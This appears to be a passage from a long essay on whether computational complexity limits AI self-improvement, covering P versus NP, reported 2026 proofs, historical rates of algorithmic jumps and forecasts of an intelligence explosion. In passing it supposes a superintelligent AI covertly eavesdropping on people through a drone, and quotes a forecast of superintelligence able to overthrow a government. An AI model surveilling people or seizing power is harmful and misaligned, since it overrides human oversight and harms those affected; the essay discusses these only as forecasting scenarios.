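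The theorem sets exact limits on what fast algorithms can guarantee for many other problems. One is Max Cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast algorithm known since the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. The unique games theorem implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless P equals NP. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's work also includes direct proofs of such limits for Max Cut and a large family of constraint problems.

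So approximation does not always get around hardness, and Gwern's second reply depends on the first. The 87.8% is again a guarantee for the worst network, and a program may do much better on the networks its users have. The theorem has little bearing on AI design, because developers compare a new model with the previous one, not with the best possible model.

### Speed, hardware and other ways around

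Gwern's third reply is that asymptotic bounds ignore constant factors. Two programs with the same bound can differ in speed by a factor of 1,000, so an AI could be far better than people at a task that is hard for both. Gwern quotes Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers, so robots would only need better "imperfect heuristics" than ours to defeat humanity.

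But if the work grows exponentially, even a large speedup adds little, as with programs that try every assignment of a formula. The reply therefore works against Naam's assumption of quadratic difficulty, but not against exponential difficulty, which he also considered plausible.

The fourth reply is that a hard problem can be swapped for an easier one. If a warehouse robot can't navigate as well as a person, its operators can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Similarly, an AI that can't design a smarter successor could run a million copies of itself. Training a champion Go player takes 15 years or more and starts with millions of children, but AlphaZero can be copied to another computer. The effects of AI therefore depend less on how hard AI is to design. The reply is weaker when applied to the speed of self-improvement, because copies need chips to run on.

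The same is true of the fifth reply, that an AI can get more hardware. Gwern objects that Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computing, whereas companies can increase theirs by factors of thousands or millions. But if OpenAI's spending on computing keeps tripling every year, a millionfold increase will take more than 12 years. Someone who expects a sudden gain without new hardware can't use this reply.

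The last reply is that small advantages can bring large rewards. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3,358. The program's expected score is 94% in a single game, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Humans have only 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each additional neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans reshaped the planet. These examples show that AI could change the world even if its progress were slowing down, but not that its progress would speed up.

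Gwern's replies succeed against the claim that complexity theory makes powerful AI impossible. They are much weaker against the narrower claim that improvements become harder to find, and Gwern accepts that returns may well diminish.

### Tasks that stay hard

Some tasks are hard in practice as well as in theory. In 2016, a complexity researcher who posts as lazygraduatestudent gave Gwern the example of working out who would win from a randomly chosen Go position with perfect play. A computer the size of the galaxy might not solve this before the end of the universe. An AI can still beat every human at Go, because people can't solve such positions either.

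The researcher's other example was cryptography. Suppose two people communicate through a wire between devices that can only edit text and encrypt it. To read their messages, even a superintelligent AI would have to break the encryption or get physical access to a device. Gwern answered that it would get physical access, for instance by sending a drone to record the sound of the keyboard. That would work, but Gwern thereby concedes that the mathematical problem may be out of reach.

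Whether complexity theory limits recursive improvement depends mainly on which kind of task AI design resembles. Random Go positions have no helpful structure, and cryptographers design ciphers to have none. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on LessWrong, suggests chip design as a better comparison. Engineers design modern processors by dividing the chip into parts and working on them separately, though someone who didn't know such processors existed might guess that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

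AI research has so far looked more like chip design, since people and AI systems keep finding improvements. lazygraduatestudent allowed for this but warned that it might not last. In their example, humans need 50 years to build an AI that thinks as fast as they do, and that AI might need another 100 to make its own design twice as good. This scenario is coherent and equivalent to a low value of r, but the 100 years are an illustration, not a figure derived from a theorem.

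### If P equals NP

Suppose instead that P equals NP and that somebody finds a fast algorithm for SAT. Machine learning would probably change more abruptly than any other part of AI.

The AI researcher François Chollet had argued that general intelligence can't exist, citing a theorem that no method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written by Yudkowsky, answers that the real world is not a random sample of all possible problems, because it contains simple patterns. For example, after a coin lands heads a thousand times in a row, heads is a good bet for the next flip. The most general method of predicting from such patterns is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out because it considers every program that could have produced the data, giving more weight to shorter ones.

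A practical SAT algorithm would make a limited version of recursive improvement possible. Suppose each example in a set has 1,000 input bits and a yes-or-no label. The problem is to find a circuit of at most 1,000 gates, each combining two bits into one, that labels every example correctly. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it on the examples, so this is a search problem in NP. There are up to about 10^7800 possible circuits, far too many to try.

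By a standard result in learning theory, if a circuit this small fits every one of about 1.8 million random examples, it will almost certainly be right on at least 99% of new examples from the same source.

Current training methods can't search in this way. They change a network slightly and keep the changes that improve its predictions, so they find patterns for which a partly correct network already does better than chance. A network with a nearly correct key to a cipher does no better than chance. With a practical SAT algorithm, a program could find the cipher's circuit as easily as any other of the same size. Programs could suddenly learn every pattern that a small circuit can produce, including those that training can't approach gradually.

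All this requires an algorithm that people can run in practice. As a SAT formula, the problem above needs a variable for the output of each gate on each example, about 1.8 billion in total. The table shows how long a supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps per second would take to solve it, ignoring constant factors.

| Running time | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1.8 × 10^9 | 2 billionths of a second |
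| n² | 3.2 × 10^18 | 3 seconds |
| n³ | 5.8 × 10^27 | 185 years |
| n⁴ | 1.0 × 10^37 | 330 billion years |

Whether an algorithm is revolutionary or just a curiosity could therefore depend on whether it takes n² or n³ steps. Even an n² algorithm might be too slow to replace the training of large language models. With this encoding, a circuit with a trillion gates and ten trillion examples would need 10^25 variables, so the algorithm would take 10^50 steps. A shorter encoding could help, but the first benefits would probably come from small patterns.

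A proof that P equals NP might not describe any fast algorithm, but people could still write one down immediately using a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. It runs every possible program side by side, gives more time to shorter ones, and checks each output until one is a correct solution. If P equals NP, this finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. However, if the shortest fast program is 10,000 bits long, the method can be 2^10,000 times slower than that program, so nobody could use it.

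A fast algorithm for hard search problems would directly help AI design only where designs can be tested quickly. For example, "Find a short program that scores at least 90% on this test" is a search problem in NP if the test runs quickly. But if testing a design means training it with 10^25 operations, the formula encoding the search has to describe that whole computation. As with AlphaEvolve, the evaluator would limit how fast improvements could compound.

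An efficient algorithm would bring many benefits besides better learning. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Fortnow expects it to "optimize everything" and help cure diseases. Gasarch, his co-blogger, doubts that civilization would get through the collapse of cryptography in good shape.

However, AI has already produced some of these gains by other means. In theory, a fast algorithm could find any proof that isn't too long. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems in 2000, theorists joked that proving P = NP would earn all $7 million. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) points out that AI now finds such proofs without that algorithm, and asks what people still need P = NP for, apart from breaking codes. Finding the algorithm would therefore bring a smaller jump as AI achieves more without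 it.

### Five possible worlds

There are more possibilities that matter than P = NP and P ≠ NP. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds that were all consistent with what theorists could prove, and all five still are.

| World | Hard search problems | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Easy even in the worst case | Only with secret keys as long as the messages |
| Heuristica | Hard in the worst case, easy on typical instances | As in Algorithmica |
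| Pessiland | Hard on typical instances, but nobody can create hard instances along with their solutions | As in Algorithmica |
| Minicrypt | People can create hard instances along with their solutions | Ordinary ciphers with short shared keys, but no public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | As in Minicrypt | Public-key encryption too |

Most cryptographers think we live in Cryptomania. Ordinary ciphers depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and exist only in the last two worlds.

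Impagliazzo and Levin showed in 1990 that if one-way functions don't exist, efficient programs can predict typical data from any efficient random process almost as well as possible. An abrupt gain in learning therefore doesn't require P = NP. It could also happen in Heuristica or even Pessiland, where many search problems stay hard, provided the prediction algorithm is fast enough to use.

This affects how forecasters should read news about encryption. Breaking one public-key method, such as elliptic curves, leaves us in Cryptomania as long as another remains secure. If AI systems broke every public-key method but no ordinary cipher, we would be in Minicrypt, and learning would be no easier than before. A general way to reverse one-way functions would be a much stronger warning of a jump in AI than either of these. Neither the US agencies nor the companies have reported anything like that.

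Fortnow calls a sixth possibility Optiland, in which people get most of the benefits of P = NP and keep their cryptography. This is possible because natural data usually has patterns that current methods can learn, while ciphers are designed to have none.

### What theorists proved in 2026

The unique games theorem was part of OpenAI's October release. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. But none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

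The next advance was closer to it. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant about formulas in ordinary algebra. It concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two functions still differ only in their signs. With 20 rows, both are sums of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that lets a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The fastest known method for the permanent takes roughly 2^n steps for n rows.

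VP contains the functions computable with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, including the determinant. VNP contains all of these functions and also the permanent. Anthropic proved that the permanent needs at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations, which eventually exceeds every polynomial. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The bound's exponent rises very slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the bound is n^2.15 for about 1,000 rows, compared with the n² steps needed just to read the table. It reaches n⁴ at 2^64 rows and n^10 at 2^1000. The proof therefore rules out algorithms only for tables too large to store. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis was similarly impractical, because nobody can run the algorithm it produced.

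The result also doesn't imply that P ≠ NP. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) explains that a real program can manipulate individual bits, which may make it much more powerful than one that only adds and multiplies. Fortnow considers the theorem the most important complexity result of the year so far, but thinks it gives no technique for handling the full power of computation.

A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent for matrix multiplication can't fall below 9/4. The result surprised even specialists. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Gasarch admits to not having even considered the possibility of such a proof.

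This theorem comes closer than any other known theorem to limiting AI, because neural networks rely heavily on matrix multiplication. But it leaves plenty of room for improvement over the schoolbook method, and it covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. Developers can instead use approximate products, matrices that are mostly zeros, or a different kind of network.

### Where P versus NP stands

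P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Experts' views have barely moved during the year. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then rose to 96% after the proof that VP ≠ VNP. That estimate leaves a 4% chance that P = NP, and the chance of a practical algorithm must be lower still.

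Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". To prove it, someone would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network of reasonable size. One reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that people have solved many problems that once looked hopeless. Fortnow's forecast warrants some caution because he acknowledges that, less than five years ago, he failed to imagine that AI would find proofs instead of just filling in their details.

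A proof that P ≠ NP should hardly change a forecast of AI progress, because it would confirm what most researchers already assume and would apply only to the worst case. To limit the speed of self-improvement, a theorem would have to define what makes one AI better than another and show how much work it takes to find a better one, starting from the designs developers already have. No known theorem does this. If P ≠ NP, r could still be far below 1 or far above it.

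## How often jumps occurred and what they imply for forecasts

No theorem determines the pace of AI-driven research, so forecasters have to judge it from experience. The table compares the best-documented fields. It gives the size of each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record where the dates allow it.

| Field and measure | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain from hardware | Largest step, in years | New ability for users? |
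|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming: solving time | 12% | 16% | Not measured | Unknown |
| MILP: solving time | 22% | 16% | Under 6 (CPLEX 6.5, 1998) | Yes |
| SAT: instances solved | 5–15% in speed | Similar over 20 years | 45–69 (Chaff, 2001) | Yes, for many formulas |
| Chess: rating | 54% in equivalent speed | 30% | 4 (2008) | No |
| Go: rating | About half a stone | About half a stone | 10–25 (AlphaGo, 2016–17) | Yes |
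| Factoring: digits in the record | 5.5 digits from both together | Included | Under 3 (RSA-200, 2005) | No |
| 3-SAT: worst-case exponent | Small, irregular cuts | None | Infinite (2026) | No |
| Language models: computation for a given loss | 170% | About 41% | 4 to 10 or more (transformer, 2017) | Gradually |

The speed figure for SAT comes from Grace, who compared competitions from 2007 to 2011. The hardware figure for language models is Moore's law, a doubling every two years, which Ho and colleagues use for comparison.

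If we leave out the 3-SAT exponent, which has no effect on real computations, three advances may have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but all three cases are doubtful. The trend before Chaff is based on two programs, the Go ratings come from different groups of players, and part of the transformer's efficiency gain came from later refinements.

The size of a step in years is also a poor guide to whether it gave anyone a new ability. The infinite step in 3-SAT helped nobody solve a formula, while CPLEX 6.5, a step of under six years, gave its users a new ability.

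Changes of slope were at least as common as jumps. Progress in linear programming slowed sharply around 2004, and the factoring record began to rise faster in the late 1990s. Sometimes a jump and a change of slope occur together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off gain in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who counted only the one-off gain would have missed most of the later improvement.

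### Surveys of many algorithms

Eight fields are a small sample, and people study them partly because something interesting happened there. Broader surveys give different impressions of how smooth progress is.

Grace looked at SAT, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, and most improvements were incremental, forming fairly smooth curves on a scale of years. In physics simulation, hardware accounted for roughly half of the progress. AI Impacts repeat these conclusions in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, but with low confidence, and note that progress in machine learning has sped up since 2013. Grace's survey predates AlphaGo and the transformer, two of the three possible jumps in the table.

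A much larger survey, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), found that progress was very uneven. It used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the exact methods for one problem. It counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case asymptotic bound. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families had barely improved, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year.

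One of the large jumps was on the maximum subarray problem, which is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. For a list of a million numbers, an algorithm by Ulf Grenander was a million times faster than checking every stretch. The median algorithm family improved by 15% a year at that input size, and at that rate a millionfold improvement would take 99 years.

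Users may gain less than such steps suggest, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would have run on a million items. One paper in 1971 replaced an exponential-time method for building optimal binary search trees, which are structures for looking up data quickly, with a cubic-time one. Another paper that year brought the time close to linear. These papers give the family a very high average rate of improvement, but few people can have experienced the change as a jump.

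Hidden constants are less of a problem than the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis might suggest. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the actual number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found almost no systematic growth in the constants. They warn that the constants may be worse in the families they couldn't reconstruct, and give fast matrix multiplication as an example. Most ordinary algorithmic improvements do save time, so theorists' most celebrated bounds may be a poor guide to them.

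The two surveys differ on how smooth progress is mainly because they measure different things. Grace mostly followed the performance of whole programs, which improve through many small changes. Sherry and Thompson recorded only new bounds, so their curves are necessarily flat between discoveries. An AI system is closer to a whole program because it combines many parts, such as an architecture, a training rule and a data pipeline. A large gain in one part may do little for the whole system, as with AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training.

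AI Impacts looked for jumps in all kinds of technology. By 2020 its researchers had examined 37 trends and found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. The ten included the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, but no algorithms. Large jumps do happen, but the count doesn't give a yearly rate, because some of the trends cover a few decades and others many centuries. The researchers had also chosen many of the trends because somebody suspected a jump in them.

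### From a count to a yearly chance

To turn a count of jumps into a probability, a forecaster needs to know how many years of history it covers. The seven practical records in the table cover about 215 years between them: 55 for chess, 32 each for linear programming and factoring, 29 each for MILP and SAT, 27 for Go, and 11 for language models. If all three possible jumps are real, the rate is

3 / 215 = 0.014 per field per year

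or about one jump in 72 years. If jumps arrive at random at a constant rate q, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−qt). For one field over ten years, that is 1 − e^(−0.14), or 13%.

Three events are too few to fix the rate precisely. Accounting for chance alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.1% a year. The choice of which events to count matters just as much. If only AlphaGo qualifies, the rate falls to 0.5% a year. If none qualifies, zero is still not a sensible estimate, so a common correction is to count half an event, which gives 0.2% a year.

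Someone who cares about new abilities would remove from the count the transformer, whose benefits grew over several years, and add CPLEX 6.5. The total would still be three, so the rate would stay the same.

The textbook survey offers a rough check. Its 113 families had 163 improvements in total. Assuming the average family had existed for 50 years, that is 5,650 years of combined history and a 2.9% chance that a given family improved in any year. About 16 families improved enormously. If each did so in one decisive step, the chance of such a step is about 0.3% per family per year, close to the stricter estimates above.

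In the 1970s, 34% of the already known families improved, equivalent to a 4.1% chance per family each year. The share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum, or that researchers had already found the easy improvements or had turned to approximate methods.

### How far the record applies to AI

The sample probably contains too many successes, because people write about problems on which progress was fast. Grace found that retrospective surveys of SAT solvers, with problems chosen after the fact, showed much faster progress than the competitions did. Sherry and Thompson drew their sample from textbooks, which removes some of this bias, and found that nearly half of their algorithm families had not improved. But the textbook sample covers bounds, not performance, so it can't simply replace the seven records. Go is among those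 records largely because AlphaGo made it famous, which is a reason to prefer a rate below 1.4%.

Benchmarks, however, can make jumps seem rarer than they were, because averages can hide them. Grace reports gains of 5–15% a year for SAT, but gains on particular problems varied widely. Researchers have partly addressed this problem by rerunning old programs release by release, which would have revealed a large general jump in CPLEX or in SAT solvers after Chaff. Those tests can't rule out jumps that affected only a few users. The same may be true of AI. Someone who needs one ability, such as proving theorems, can see a sudden change that appears spread over a year or more in an index of many abilities.

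Some methods save more as the computation grows, which is a more serious difficulty. In the textbook survey, better algorithms for finding the nearest neighbor of a point sped up the search 15-fold for 100 points and about four-million-fold for 100 million. If such a method develops while computers are growing, its gains are gradual, as they were with the number field sieve. But a method that arrives when computers are already large could bring its whole saving at once. Training a language model now uses far more computation than in 2017, so a new idea whose advantage grows with computation, as the transformer's did, might cause a larger jump today than the transformer did.

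Developers may be slow to adopt a method that looks unimpressive in small experiments, and training the first large model with it would take months. A new method also cannot save more computation than the current one wastes. Because that amount is unknown for language models, the objection still widens the range of plausible jumps, but it does not show that a jump is likely.

Finally, solvers and factoring are mature fields in which specialists refine methods for precisely defined problems. AI research is younger, and a simple new idea can still reorganize it, so the record of the mature fields may understate how often jumps occur in AI. Their history gives this objection some support, since Chaff came early in the modern history of SAT solvers and the textbook algorithms improved most often in the 1970s. If we count only language-model training, one jump in 11 years gives a rate of 9% a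 year, though a single event is compatible with annual rates from 0.2% to 51%.

A jump is also harder to achieve in a young field by this definition, because young fields improve quickly. An idea could transform language models and still fall far short of the 20,000-fold improvement in training efficiency that a moderate jump requires. The objection is therefore a better reason to expect large gains in AI than to expect gains that break the trend.

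### If AI multiplies research effort

The rates given so far are for research done by people. Grace warned in 2013 that they might be of little use for predicting progress after human-level AI, because AI systems doing research could be more productive and more numerous, and would attract more investment.

The simplest adjustment assumes that jumps arrive in proportion to research effort instead of calendar time. If AI does the work of ten times as many researchers but computing power for experiments stays the same, the square-root rule that Cotra uses gives 3.2 times the effort. If computing power grows as well, effort could rise tenfold. The table shows the chance of at least one jump in a given field within five years.

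| Past jumps counted | Present effort | 3.2 times the effort | 10 times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (half an event) | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| AlphaGo only | 2% | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 7% | 20% | 50% |

The figures in the last column are probably too high, because researchers duplicate each other's work and easy ideas run out, as the falling rate of improvement in the textbook survey suggests.

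It is uncertain how much extra research effort AI can supply. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled made Davidson much more confident in the first link but only slightly changed Davidson's confidence in the other two. Progress doubled while training computation grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra chips. But a shortage of computing for experiments could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace, and nobody has tested that. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable.

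Extra research effort would also speed up ordinary progress, which could matter more than jumps. If training efficiency improved twice as fast as before, by 7.3-fold a year, ten years of progress at the old rate would take five years without any jump. A ten-year jump measured against the new trend would require a saving of about 420 million-fold. Forecasters might therefore record fewer jumps during a period when AI progress was accelerating rapidly.

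### Current forecasts

Most current forecasts of very fast progress depend on this kind of acceleration rather than on one decisive algorithm. Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Lorica notes that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

An avalanche would be many advances in a short time. Fourteen improvements that each halved the computation needed for training would together reduce it about 16,000-fold, close to ten years of progress at the old rate, although none of them would be remarkable alone. The rarity of single jumps is therefore weak evidence against Pachocki's forecast. CPLEX 6.5, which combined many ideas, is a better precedent for it than any single jump.

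However, testing a training method costs much more than checking a proof, which weakens the comparison with mathematics. OpenAI's falling loss, the other evidence for the forecast, may partly reflect the backlog of human research that gw describes. Forecasters also can't tell from loss which abilities will come next. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

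The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has gone further than Pachocki. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reasons are AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and evidence such as METR's that AI already speeds up AI research.

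The evidence from METR and OpenAI supports a faster pace, but it isn't enough to support Patel's forecast that the gains will reach every field by 2030. METR's evidence comes from well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's agents still fail at many research tasks. The forecast assumes either that AI research is mostly like those well-specified tasks or that the remaining failures will soon disappear.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to research, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's research on returns is consistent with a wide range of dates, since its estimates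 fall both above and below the level at which progress would accelerate.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and the gap is indeed not large compared with the historical record. Spread evenly over the years until 2029, Erdil's 20% is about 10% a year and Kokotajlo's 50% is 28% a year. Paul Christiano's forecast is higher still. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year.

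The count of jumps gives a base rate of at most 1.4% a year, and even Erdil's figure is about seven times that. The comparison is loose, because an intelligence explosion is a different event from a tenfold or thousandfold saving in one field. But it shows that past jumps alone can't justify any of these forecasts. The forecasts all also depend on the premise that AI is changing the rate of research, and the best evidence for that is less than two years old.

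In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept much of that premise but dispute what would follow from it. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

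The history of solvers partly fits their argument. Commercial MILP solvers were slow to adopt published ideas, but once CPLEX 6.5 included them, users only had to install the new release to get them. AI companies can adopt a better training method just as directly, so slow institutions would delay AI's effects on hospitals or courts more than its effects on AI research.
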